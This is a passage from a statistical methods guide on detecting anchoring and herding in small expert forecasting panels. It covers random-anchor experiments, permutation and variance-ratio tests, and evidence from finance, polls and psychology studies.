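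Much of the early research used trivia that participants had little reason to care about. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the psychologist Scott Plous describes a survey, published in 1989, on a subject people had thought about a great deal, the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Between 1985 and 1987, he gave several versions to more than 2,000 respondents. Some first said whether the chance was greater or less than 1 per cent, others whether it was greater or less than 90 per cent (99 in one version), and a third group saw no number. Compared with the group that saw no number, estimates were lower after the 1 per cent question and higher after the 90 or 99 per cent question. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about them seemed to affect the result.

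Nuclear war is like the events that expert panels forecast in that nobody could look up the answer. But anchors of 1 and 90 per cent are more extreme than most published forecasts, and a moderate number may have a different effect.

In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) use random anchors to shift people's beliefs and see what else changes, so they needed to know which anchors shift beliefs most. In July 2024 they asked 1,012 people in Israel whether the likelihood of a recession that quarter was higher or lower than an anchor of either 5 or 40 per cent, and then asked for an estimate. The two groups' average estimates differed by only 3.49 percentage points, or 0.10 of the distance between the anchors. Both anchors turned out to be below what respondents already believed on average. With 1,257 new respondents and anchors of 10 and 80 per cent,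 the difference was 16.09 points, or 0.23 of the distance.

A further 1,030 people each saw one of 51 anchors, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of two. Average estimates ranged from about 42 to 63 per cent. They hardly varied for anchors up to 40 per cent, rose most steeply between 40 and 55, more gently between 80 and 90, and then levelled off. An analyst who had tried only 5 and 40 per cent might have concluded that these people barely anchor. All of them answered with a slider and still anchored, so a visual scale does not reliably prevent anchoring, though it largely did in the studies by Röseler and colleagues.

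Part of the effect also lasts. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked 895 of the second-round respondents again, without any anchor, an average of 8.8 days later. People who had seen 80 per cent still gave estimates 4.71 points higher than people who had seen 10 per cent, a little under a third of the original difference. The remaining gap was about the same after 10 to 14 days as after 5 to 9.

### Choosing the anchors and adding a group without one

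The recession results suggest placing one anchor well below the panel's likely private median and the other well above it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues recommend a pilot, and conjecture that anchors at the 5th and 95th percentiles of unanchored estimates produce close to the largest effect. The chapter *Anchoring effect*, which gives instructions for classroom experiments, puts the usual anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean, or at about the 15th and 85th percentiles if the estimates are bell-shaped.

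Anchors further from the panel's likely answers can shift estimates more, which makes anchoring easier to detect. But people may give distant anchors less weight, and an expert who sees an absurd number will guess what the question is for. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the answers the panel would give without an anchor seem a reasonable compromise. The analyst has to estimate these percentiles, because a panel of ten is too small to set members aside for calibration. A few outside specialists can answer the new questions beforehand to provide the estimates. If that isn't possible, the analyst can take the spread of the panel's first-session answers to the companion questions and centre it on a guess at the median. A bad guess could put both anchors on the same side of the panel's answers, as happened with 5 and 40 per cent.

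A group given no anchor shows whether both anchors had an effect or only one. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues included such a group in an experiment where people estimated how much the average household gives to charity each year. Averaged on a log scale, the estimates were about 140 shekels after an anchor of 120, about 300 with no anchor, and about 960 after an anchor of 12,000. On the same scale, the low anchor moved the average estimate 80 per cent of the way from the unanchored average to the anchor, but the high anchor moved it only 32 per cent of the way. The anchoring index, 0.41, is an average of these two proportions that gives more weight to the more distant anchor. It could be much too low for a published forecast that is close to what the experts would have said anyway.

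Splitting the ten-member panel into three groups would leave three or four people in each, too few for a useful test. The outside specialists who help set the anchors can serve as the no-anchor group, provided they resemble the panel.

### Random numbers and reliable ones

Plous also describes an experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), in which estate agents toured a house in Tucson that had been appraised at 135,000 dollars. All the agents received the same ten pages of information, except that the listing price varied. Agents who saw a price of 119,900 dollars valued the house at 114,204 on average, and those who saw 149,900 valued it at 128,754. The index is 0.49. But a listing price usually reflects what somebody knows about the house, so an agent should probably give it some weight, and the experiment can't show how much of the 0.49 was excessive. Only about one agent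 in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations, so asking experts what influenced them is a poor substitute for a test.

The analyst can separate anchoring from reasonable use of a number by presenting the same numbers with different labels. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives a clear definition of this contrast. The study put 50 factual questions to language models, with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. In one condition each anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other the same anchor came from a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculates an anchoring index on a log scale for each condition and calls the difference source selectivity:

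*S* = index with the reliable label − index with the random label.

Any movement towards a number labelled as random is anchoring, and *S* is the extra weight people give the number when it has the reliable label. Suppose a panel's index is 0.15 with the random label and 0.45 with the reliable one, so *S* is 0.30. If the source deserves a weight of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the members have given it 0.25 too much. On the simplest reading, they would have given 0.15 to any number, and the other 0.10 comes from trusting this source too much. A large *S* therefore shows that people distinguish between sources, but the analyst still has to judge whether they give the better source the right weight.

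Jhang makes the related point that when a model can already answer a factual question correctly, it may reasonably ignore both labels. Results varied widely between models. When asked for a single answer, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 for random numbers, and gpt-oss-120b about 0.04. These averages are descriptive and are not evidence about human experts, but the design would work with people.

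An analyst can't honestly call an invented number reliable, but can use two published forecasts that disagree. A computer randomly picks one of them for each member. The analyst tells some members who published the figure, and tells the rest only that a computer picked it at random, which is also true. The two publishers should be about equally respected, or members may be reacting to the name. Forecasts that are far enough apart may be hard to find. The test also needs four groups, one for each combination of forecast and description, so it suits a larger set of outside specialists better than a panel of ten.

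### Experiments with experts

Irrelevant numbers can cause a large shift in doctors' probability estimates, even though doctors make such estimates as part of their work. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), 191 physicians in Iowa rated the chance that hypothetical patients had a blood clot in the lung. Their average estimate was 23 per cent after a low anchor and 53 per cent after a high one, a difference of about 1.3 in log-odds. Making the doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the effect.

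The doctors' treatment choices, however, were no different in the two groups. An anchor may affect the number an expert reports more than the belief the expert acts on. Similarly, in the recession experiments, the shift carried over to people's estimates of unemployment in percentages but had no detectable effect when they described unemployment in words. It would be sensible to ask a panel for a practical recommendation along with each probability. If different anchors lead to different probabilities but the same recommendations, anchoring is less of a concern for a reader who needs to make a decision.

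*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) found no anchoring in a trial with 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, who reviewed a paper invented for the study. Half saw an animated chart with a strong result, and the other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the result looked much weaker. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise. If they didn't anchor on their first scores, their revised scores should match those of the group that saw the working chart from the start.

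| Score | Frozen chart, before revision | Frozen chart, after revision | Working chart throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

Neither revised score was significantly lower than the score for the working chart, and the reviewers' revisions eliminated the whole difference in the evaluation score. This is decent evidence that researchers can abandon a first judgement when an obvious fault that nobody is to blame for explains the error.

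The evidence on the overall score is much weaker. The frozen chart had lowered it by only half a point, which left little anchoring to detect. If the first score is the anchor, the averages imply a *w* of about 0.25. Liu and colleagues measure differences by the probability that a random reviewer from the working-chart group gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no difference. This probability was 0.59 before the revision and 0.50 after it, but the second figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.61, so substantial anchoring remains possible. Of the 54 reviewers who could revise, 39 left their overall score unchanged, perhaps because they were anchored or because better results in one chart did not seem worth a full point. Among reviewers with little confidence in their own judgement, those who first saw the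 frozen chart did give lower revised scores than those in the working-chart group, but there were only 13 such reviewers in each group.

The anchor in this trial was also the reviewer's own earlier score, so the result is relevant to whether panel members revise enough in the second round, after the discussion. It is much less relevant to whether they anchor on a figure someone else published.

### A test with ten members

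Suppose the analyst gives five members an anchor of 10 per cent and five an anchor of 60 per cent. In log-odds the anchors are −2.20 and 0.41, so they are 2.60 apart. If *w* is 0.4, the expected difference between the groups is 0.4 × 2.60 = 1.04. For a panel with a private median of 29 per cent, the low group's answers should centre on about 20 per cent and the high group's on about 41 per cent.

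The analyst's chance of detecting this shift depends on how much the members would differ without an anchor. If the private spread is 1, one standard deviation either side of 29 per cent runs from 13 to 53 per cent. The anchor also draws the members of each group together, so the reported spread within a group is (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.6, and the expected shift is 1.7 times this spread. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would then detect the shift in about four panels out of five (a power of about 80 per cent). A one-sided test is appropriate because anchoring predicts the direction of the shift, but the analyst must choose it in advance.

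This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out within-person noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would cut the power to roughly 70 per cent. A smaller *w* would lower the power much more, because the shift shrinks while the spread grows. At *w* = 0.2 the power is about 24 per cent, and restoring it to 80 per cent would take about 30 people in each group.

A permutation test suits so few answers because it doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. Suppose the low group answers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 35 per cent, and the high group 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The averages in log-odds are −1.41 and −0.39, a difference of 1.02. If the anchors had no effect, each member would have given the same answer in either group. The actual grouping would then be one of 252 equally likely ways to split the ten answers into two fives. The analyst calculates the difference for every split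 and counts the splits where it is at least as large as the actual difference. There are five, including the actual one, so the *p*-value is 5/252, or about 0.02.

Dividing 1.02 by 2.60 gives an estimate of 0.39 for *w*. The usual formula for two small groups gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.73. The test therefore shows that the reference values affected the answers, but not whether the effect was small or large.

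The permutation test soon becomes useless with smaller groups. Six people can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The result is that low only if the three highest answers all come from the group given the high reference value, and a single overlap makes it non-significant. Large groups can be split in too many ways to list, so Liu and colleagues used 100,000 random reshufflings instead.

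### Using several questions for each member

The test can give a panel much more information if each member answers several questions, some with a high anchor and some with a low one. *Anchoring effect* suggests that 20 participants are enough for simple designs of this kind. *Anchoring heuristic* describes a version from a 2022 study by Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle. It uses eight pairs of similar questions, such as how many gold medals Japan and Australia each won at the 2012 Olympics. One question in each pair has an anchor at 10 per cent of the true number, and the other has one at 190 per cent. A person's score is the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors, averaged over the pairs.

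Forecasts have no known true values from which to set the anchors, and two forecasting questions are seldom similar enough to form a pair. It is safer for every question to appear with both anchors, each seen by half the panel. To arrange this for ten members and six questions, the analyst first puts the members into five random pairs. One member of each pair gets a random pattern of three high and three low anchors, and the other gets the mirror image. The first two pairs might look like this:

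| Member | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Question 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | low | low | high | low | high |
| B | low | high | high | low | high | low |
| C | low | low | high | high | high | low |
| D | high | high | low | low | low | high |

Every question then has five high and five low anchors, and every member has three of each. A member who always gives high probabilities therefore raises the high-anchor and low-anchor averages equally, and so does a question about a likely event. The analyst averages the shifts, measured in log-odds, over the six questions. For the permutation test, the reshuffled layouts must follow the same rules as the original. Each pair has 20 possible patterns, so five pairs have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible layouts, and a random sample of 10,000 is enough.

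The test now compares 30 high-anchor answers with 30 low-anchor ones. If the questions have similar spreads and anchor distances, and a member's answers are otherwise independent, the test's power at *w* = 0.2 rises from about 24 to about 80 per cent. At *w* = 0.4, the margin of error on *w* falls from about 0.34 to about 0.12.

This *w* is an average for new questions with numbers that the analyst supplied. It may differ from the weight that members gave to the published 10 per cent, which came with arguments and a named source and which they may have known for a year. People's anchoring on one question also has a low correlation with their anchoring on another. The analyst can therefore treat the result as a plausible value for the main question, with a wider margin than the calculation gives.

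### Preventing leakage

If members compare notes before answering, the analyst can underestimate *w*. Suppose two people in each group of five hear the other group's number and end up anchored halfway between the two numbers. Only the other three in each group still contribute to the shift, so it falls from 1.04 to about 0.62. All members should therefore complete the session within a day or two and agree not to discuss it until everyone has finished. At the end of the session, the analyst can also ask whether they heard anything about the numbers beforehand.

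An anchor in one question might also affect answers to other questions. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested for this by asking the same people about recessions, vaccines and charity, with unrelated questions in between. The recession anchor had no detectable effect on the other answers. The risk is greater for a panel because its questions are all on one subject. The same paper cites an older experiment with closely related quantities, in which an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate had much less influence on estimates of its width. The analyst can reduce the risk by separating the most similar questions and giving each panel member the questions in a different order.

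Panel members should never see a random anchor for the main question. They give their second private estimate only two weeks after the session, and the recession anchors still had an effect after 10 to 14 days. For the same reason, any new question that overlaps heavily with the main one should be left out.

### Deception and debriefing

Some anchoring experiments rely on deception. Tversky and Kahneman rigged their wheel, and Liu and colleagues told reviewers that the study was about new types of media. Experts who discover that an analyst has misled them may not take part again and may doubt the rest of the exercise.

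The analyst can run this test without lying to the panel. The question "Is the probability higher or lower than 60 per cent?" contains no false claim, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues recommend this kind of question partly for that reason, though they acknowledge that it is still a manipulation that participants can't see. Members may take the 60 as a hint, so the invitation should say that some questions test the procedure and contain numbers that carry no information. This notice may weaken the effect and make the estimate of *w* too low, but that is worth accepting if the analyst hopes to consult the panel again.

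The peer-review trial is a good model for debriefing participants. Before revealing the study's purpose, the experimenters asked participants whether they suspected deception and, if so, what they thought the study was really about. They planned to exclude anyone who had guessed correctly, but nobody had. They then explained the true purpose and excluded the data of anyone who did not consent to its use.

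They debriefed each participant as soon as that person had finished. A panel's analyst should wait until the last member has finished, because a member who already knows the purpose could tell the others. The debriefing should still come before the group discussion. It should identify the questions that included random numbers, give both numbers for each, and explain that the numbers were assigned at random. Members can then withdraw their answers or give new ones. If a member consents, the analyst keeps their original answers for the test, but doesn't publish any individual's anchored answer as a forecast.

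## Testing whether the estimates are too close together

Often the analyst's only evidence is the answers a panel has already given. The analyst can still check whether those answers are too close together, because under the anchor-weight model the reported spread is (1 − *w*) times the private spread.

To judge whether estimates are too close together, the analyst has to estimate how much the experts would have differed without the reference value. The ten experts in the first example, whose answers ran from 12 to 30 per cent, had a spread of about 0.4. That much agreement would be surprising on a question that divides a field, but ordinary on one where everyone works from the same good data.

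### What to compare the spread with

The most direct test compares the panel with a similar one that has never seen the suspected number. The usual statistic is the variance ratio, which is the unexposed panel's variance divided by the exposed panel's. If everyone has the same anchor weight *w* and the answers contain no noise, the model predicts a ratio of 1/(1 − *w*)², which is 4 when *w* = 0.5.

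The variance ratio squares each answer's distance from its group's mean, so one extreme answer can dominate the result. The usual cut-offs also assume that the answers follow a bell curve. The Brown–Forsythe test is more robust because it compares the average absolute distance of each group's answers from that group's median.

Sometimes the panel can serve as its own comparison. If the suspected number first appeared in the briefing, the private first round shows how much the members differed before they saw it. The same people answered both times, so the analyst needs a paired test, such as the Pitman–Morgan test. For each member, the analyst calculates the sum of the two answers and the first answer minus the second. If the two rounds are equally spread out, these sums and differences should be uncorrelated across the panel. A positive correlation means the second round is narrower.

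This comparison fails if the members had read the number a year earlier, because the number may then have narrowed the spread of estimates in both rounds. It also can't separate anchoring from herding if the briefing arrives with the other members' answers, as it does in the schedule for ten members. An analyst who can ask for one more private answer should collect it after the briefing and before members see one another's estimates.

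Another comparison uses the five companion questions in the schedule, for which no well-known figure exists. The same panel answers them, but some questions are harder than others, so the analyst has to allow for ordinary differences between questions. To do this, the analyst can take the logarithm of each companion question's spread and calculate how unusual the main question's value would be as one more draw from the same distribution. This is better than ranking the six questions by spread, because the main question would have the smallest spread by luck one time in six, and a rank test would need at least 19 companion questions to reach the 5 per cent level.

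Finally, the analyst can wait for the outcomes and calculate the ratio of the panel's error to its disagreement. If the members' dates for an event differ by a few months and it happens ten years later than they predicted, their agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy. The ratio works for dates and amounts, but not for a single probability, because an event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome has a finite log-odds value from which to measure the error. For probabilities, the analyst needs many resolved questions to compare the panel's average forecast with the share of events that occurred.

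Of these comparisons, within-person noise comes closest to giving an absolute minimum for the spread, since even people with identical beliefs would differ by about that much.

### A panel of ten worked through

Suppose a published report gives a probability of 30 per cent, and ten experts who have read it answer 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 35, 35 and 40 per cent. Their spread, measured as the standard deviation of the log-odds, is about 0.21. Ten similar people who have not read the report answer 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30, 30 and 40 per cent, with a spread of about 0.60.

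The variance ratio is about 7.9. If the two groups had equal spreads, a ratio above 3.18 would occur 5 per cent of the time, and one of at least 7.9 about once in 400 times. The test is one-sided because the panel's estimates should be closer together if everyone anchored to a similar degree. The Brown–Forsythe test also indicates a narrower spread among the experts who had read the report. Their estimates are on average 0.14 from their median, compared with 0.50 for the other experts, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.003.

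The companion questions give a similar result if the panel's spreads on them are, say, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The spread of 0.21 is far below all five on the logarithmic scale. The usual formula for predicting one more value gives a *t* of 3.75 with four degrees of freedom, or a *p*-value of about 0.01. With so few questions, the *p*-value depends heavily on the assumption that the logarithms follow a bell curve.

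The agreement is unusual, but these tests don't identify its cause. The variance ratio would be the same if the ten experts had clustered around 10 per cent or 60 per cent, as long as their log-odds were equally close together. If the experts anchored on the report, their answers should also be close to 30 per cent.

To test this, the analyst measures each answer's distance from 30 per cent instead of from the group's own median. The average distance is 0.14 for the experts who had read the report and 0.60 for the others (*p* ≈ 0.007). A narrow panel can pass this test just because it is narrow, if its members would have centred on 30 per cent anyway, so it helps to compare the centres too. The average log-odds correspond to 31 per cent for the readers and 21 per cent for the others, so the readers' answers are closer together and also centred much nearer to the published figure.

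The model gives two estimates of *w* from these data. The readers' average, which is slightly past the published figure, implies a *w* of about 1, and the narrower spread implies about 0.65. Noise could explain much of the difference, because it keeps the answers apart even when everyone starts from the same number, which makes the estimate from the spread too low. A much larger difference would be evidence against anchoring on the published figure, for example if a panel's answers were close together but their average had moved away from that figure.

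All twenty answers are multiples of five, so we also need to check whether rounding could explain why they are so close together. If the readers' private values were scattered evenly within the ranges that round to their answers, their spread would be only about 0.22. In the most extreme case, where each private value lies at whichever end of its range makes the panel most scattered, the spread is 0.32 and the variance ratio is 3.6, still above the cut-off. But people who say "30" may be rounding to the nearest ten. If the five answers of 30 could stand for anything between 25 and 35 per cent, the most extreme spread is 0.35 and the ratio falls to 2.9. Rounding is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation.

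The five answers of exactly 30 per cent do not prove copying. Two of the ten people who had not read the report also said 30, and a difference of five to two or larger would arise by chance about 17 per cent of the time.

### How little ten people can show

The worked example has an unusually clear result. With a more moderate anchor weight, the same test would often find nothing. The table shows the model's predictions for two separate groups whose answers follow a bell curve and contain no noise.

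| Anchor weight *w* | Predicted variance ratio | Power with ten people in each group | People needed in each group for 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 15% | about 125 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 42% | about 26 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 84% | about 10 |

At *w* = 0.4, the predicted ratio of 2.8 is below the cut-off of 3.18, so the test misses the effect more often than it detects it. If the private spread is 1 and within-person noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier calculation for random anchors, the power falls to about 35 per cent. The test using random anchors of 10 and 60 per cent had roughly 70 per cent power at the same *w* and noise, with ten people in total. Estimating a spread well takes many more people than estimating an average.

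Even with an unlimited number of unexposed people for comparison, a panel of ten would have only about 58 per cent power at *w* = 0.4 without noise, because the panel's own spread remains uncertain. Pairing each member's answers from before and after the briefing can give more power. If the paired answers correlate at 0.8, the Pitman–Morgan test has about 70 per cent power with ten people.

A result above the 5 per cent cut-off is therefore very weak evidence that a small panel is free of anchoring. The analyst should report the variance ratio with its confidence interval. When two groups of ten are compared, the interval extends from about a quarter of the estimate to four times it, or from about 2 to 32 in the worked example.

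### The objection that the experts share information

Shared information could explain every result in the worked example. If the report contains a careful study that supports a figure near 30 per cent, experts who have read it should agree more than people who haven't, and their estimates should be closer to 30.

A better comparison group can answer part of this objection. The analyst can give the unexposed group the same report with its headline figure removed, so that both groups see the evidence. If members of the group without the figure still disagree with one another much more, the evidence alone doesn't explain the panel's agreement. The analyst can also test a single panel by having members read the evidence, answer privately, and then answer again after seeing the figure. Neither test works if the evidence makes the figure obvious or if people who haven't been shown the figure already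 know it.

Companion questions are a useful comparison if the members share as much reading on them as on the main question. Common training and literature should then narrow the spread of answers on every question by a similar amount, so an unusually small spread on the main question needs another explanation. But if one excellent study bears only on the main question, this comparison can't show whether its evidence or its headline number drew the estimates together.

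A test based on outcomes can answer the objection more fully. People who share good information may all be wrong together, but an outsider shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their error by comparing their forecasts with a number they had all seen. Finance has enough resolved forecasts to test for this.

### Comparing errors with disagreement

Several stock analysts usually forecast a company's earnings per share, and the company announces the actual figure within a year or so. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2018) used such forecasts from 1987 to 2004 for 1,663 American companies and more than 1,100 in Europe and Japan. They divided the typical error of the average forecast by the typical disagreement between analysts. The ratio was about 10 for companies in the S&P index, 40 for all the American companies, 20 for British and Japanese companies and 7 for the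 rest of Europe. The paper's summary gives a lower range, 3 to 10, so the exact values should not carry much weight.

For forecasts a year ahead, assuming that earnings would stay the same was about as accurate as the analysts' average forecast and less biased. Guedj and Bouchaud argue that rational forecasters should disagree by about as much as they err, and that only copying can explain such a large gap between disagreement and error.

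This conclusion is too strong. Let ρ again be the correlation between the experts' errors, and *n* the number of experts. If all the experts are equally accurate and none leans systematically high or low, the error of their average divided by their spread is about

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*) / (1 − ρ)].

If 16 analysts, roughly the average number covering an S&P company, made independent errors, the ratio would be 0.25, because averaging cancels most of the error. A ratio of 1 requires a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors, and a ratio of 10 requires 0.99, which means that almost all of the error is shared. Copying could produce such a high correlation, but so could an unforeseen lawsuit or recession, which would make all the analysts miss by a similar amount even if they had worked independently.

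Two simulations show that copying alone could explain the ratio. In *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* (Curty and Marsili, 2018), artificial forecasters choose between using private information and copying a sample of their peers. Copying works well as long as enough others gather information, so nearly everyone ends up copying, and the ratio reaches about 5 to 10. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (Gualdi and De Martino, 2009) reports a ratio of about 5 in a related model when private information was most unevenly spread, and values closer to 1 otherwise. But both models leave out shocks that hit every forecaster's private information at once, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the real ratio comes from copying.

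Even so, Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between how much the analysts disagreed about an S&P company and the size of their error. Errors tended to be smaller for companies on which the analysts agreed closely, but they were still much larger than the agreement suggested.

### Tests for herding that allow for common shocks

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test for herding that should remain valid when forecasters have correlated information or face common shocks. It measures how often forecasts are above or below the outcome. Forecasters who honestly report the median of their beliefs should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whether their forecasts are above or below the consensus others had already published. Forecasters who herd shift their forecasts from what they believe towards the consensus. This lowers forecasts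 that are above the consensus, so they exceed the outcome less than half the time, and raises forecasts that are below it, so they fall short of the outcome less than half the time.

The analyst calculates both proportions and averages them. An average of 0.5 means no herding, a lower value means herding, and a higher one means anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Averaging protects the test against common shocks. Suppose an unexpected boom raises everyone's earnings, so that forecasts above the consensus are too high only 30 per cent of the time, while forecasts below it are too low 70 per cent of the time. The average is still 0.5. With herding, both proportions might be 40 per cent, and the average would be 0.4.

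Bernhardt and colleagues found that earnings analysts anti-herd, meaning that they overshoot the consensus in the direction of their own private information. Guedj and Bouchaud concluded almost the opposite about the same profession. Closeness alone is poor evidence of imitation, because analysts can exaggerate their differences and still look tightly grouped compared with a large shock that none of them expected.

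Other designs do find herding. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, which also studies earnings forecasts, uses a result from game theory: if forecasters want to be close to one another, the spread of their forecasts shrinks as the number of forecasters grows. The paper tests this using mergers between brokerage firms, which change the number of analysts for reasons that have little to do with any one company's earnings. The results support an incentive to herd. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied buy and sell recommendations. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer, which suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and so give less weight to agreement.

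Different tests can give opposite results on the same data. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied several tests to monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, some going back to the mid-1990s, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. One test examined whether forecasters above the consensus later revised downwards, and those below it upwards. It indicated herding in 86 per cent of cases with the current consensus, but in only 44 per cent with an older one that forecasters were more certain to have seen. A test based on forecast errors indicated herding in about 18 per cent of cases, anti-herding in about 31 per cent and neither in 51 per cent. The test by Bernhardt and colleagues also indicated anti-herding more often than herding.

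Noise is a likely reason for the disagreement. A forecaster who happens to give an unusually high figure one month will probably give a more typical one later, even without looking at anyone else's, and this looks like a move towards the consensus. The same thing can happen between two rounds of a panel, so outliers who move towards the middle after a discussion haven't necessarily yielded to the group.

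The test by Bernhardt and colleagues can be adapted to anchoring by replacing the consensus with the suspected reference value. If experts anchor on a published date of 2040, those who forecast a later date will tend to be too early, and those who forecast an earlier date will tend to be too late. The test needs many forecasts of dates or amounts. With 100 independent forecasts on each side of the reference value, a test statistic of 0.4 would be nearly three standard errors below the 0.5 expected without anchoring. Ten experts' forecasts of one event don't count as ten independent forecasts, because they are all compared with the same outcome.

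### Anchored forecasts of economic data

The clearest evidence of anchoring among professional forecasters comes from Campbell and Sharpe's *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (2007). Campbell and Sharpe studied average forecasts of monthly American economic figures, such as retail sales and consumer confidence, from the early 1990s to March 2006. They suspected that forecasters anchor on the previous month's figure or the average of the previous three months' figures.

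Their test uses the same model as this account. Suppose last month's index was 100, the forecasters' evidence points to 110, and they give last month's figure a weight of 0.4. They will forecast 106. The forecast is 6 above the anchor, and on average the outcome will be another 4 above the forecast. In general, the expected error is the gap between forecast and anchor multiplied by γ, where

γ = *w*/(1 − *w*), and so *w* = γ/(1 + γ).

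Campbell and Sharpe estimated γ by regressing the errors on the gaps. The estimate of γ was significantly positive for eight of the ten series. It was 0.71 for consumer confidence, which implies a *w* of about 0.4, and 0.25 for retail sales, which implies a *w* of 0.2. They put the typical excess weight at about 30 per cent. For retail sales, the gap explained a quarter of the variation in the errors.

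Shared information can't easily explain this pattern. All the forecasters knew last month's figure and should have used it, because it was informative. But if they had given it the right weight, the gap between their forecast and that figure would not have predicted their errors. The estimated γ therefore measures only the excess weight, which is anchoring in the strict sense.

To check whether the errors depended on the gap between the forecast and the anchor or just on the forecast being high or low, the researchers estimated separate effects for the forecast and the anchor. Anchoring predicts that these effects will be equal in size and opposite in sign, and for consumer confidence they were 0.76 and −0.74. The test clearly rejected this prediction only for consumer prices without food and energy, where forecasters had predicted 0.2 per cent in 117 of 176 months, so there was little variation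 to study.

These results still call for caution, because the regressions used the whole period and so show a pattern that forecasters at the start could not have known about. The data were also averages, so they don't show whether everyone anchored a little or a few people anchored a lot. Investors seem to have noticed the pattern, because bond yields reacted to the unpredictable part of each error but had no detectable reaction to the part that anchoring would predict. This suggests that readers who know the anchor can correct for it, at least after years of monthly outcomes.

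### Polls that agree too closely

Election polls have a benchmark that expert panels lack, because random sampling makes polls differ by a calculable amount even if every pollster uses the same methods and public opinion doesn't change. If each poll samples 1,000 people and a candidate has about 50 per cent support, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose ten such polls have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The test statistic is nine times the squared ratio of the actual to the expected standard deviation, or about 2.3. With nine degrees of freedom, chance would produce a value this low only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Shared information about the voters cannot explain such a small spread, because sampling error should remain even if every pollster knows the true level of support.

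The test does not identify which practice caused the agreement. Pollsters may have adjusted their results towards the average or withheld polls that looked odd. Some may also have weighted their samples by how people voted last time, a legitimate method that makes results vary less than the simple formula implies. A panel organiser should likewise check whether any experts declined to answer or withdrew an unusual estimate, since the missing estimates would narrow the spread even if no one had anchored.

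Experts' probabilities have no comparable sampling error. Two experts who understand the same evidence perfectly could both be right to give exactly the same probability.

### When anchoring does not narrow the spread

All the spread tests assume that an anchored panel's estimates are close together. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt this in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*. They asked 732 people in the United States about the price of a night in a four-star hotel in central Rome on a particular date. Some participants first said whether the average price was higher or lower than $134, and others were given $546 instead. A control group saw no anchor. Most participants then drew a histogram of how they thought the prices were distributed, and the rest gave a single estimate of the average.

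The histograms let us separate two kinds of spread: how wide each person's histogram is, and how much the histograms' averages differ from person to person.

| Group | Average of the histograms (dollars) | Typical spread within one person's histogram | Spread between people's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 363 | 151 | 99.5 |
| Low anchor (134) | 339 | 141 | 89.9 |
| High anchor (546) | 418 | 134 | 105.6 |

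Both anchors narrowed the individual histograms significantly, by about 7 and 11 per cent. Without an anchor, the histograms had a longer tail towards high prices, with an average skewness of 0.36. The high anchor nearly removed this asymmetry, reducing the skewness to 0.05. The low anchor raised it to 0.48, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The spread between people, which is what a panel test measures, did not shrink consistently. It was about 10 per cent smaller than the control group's after the low anchor and 6 per cent larger after the high one. The anchoring index for the histograms was 0.16, so the model with a single *w* predicts a spread of about 84 dollars in both anchored groups, but the actual spreads were 90 dollars after the low anchor and 106 after the high one. This comparison is imperfect because the estimates are prices in dollars, not probabilities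 in log-odds, and higher prices naturally vary more. But even as a share of the average price, the spread hardly shrank. It was 27 per cent in the control group, 27 per cent after the low anchor and 25 per cent after the high one.

Anchoring can widen a panel's spread when people anchor to different degrees. Suppose a panel's private estimates centre on 20 per cent with a spread of 0.6, and a published report says 60 per cent. Half the members give the report a weight of 0.8 and the others ignore it. The panel then splits into two clusters, and its overall spread rises to about 0.84. This panel would look unusually independent on a variance ratio, although half its members have largely repeated the report. The analyst should therefore plot the answers and look for a cluster near the reference value, even when the panel disagrees widely.

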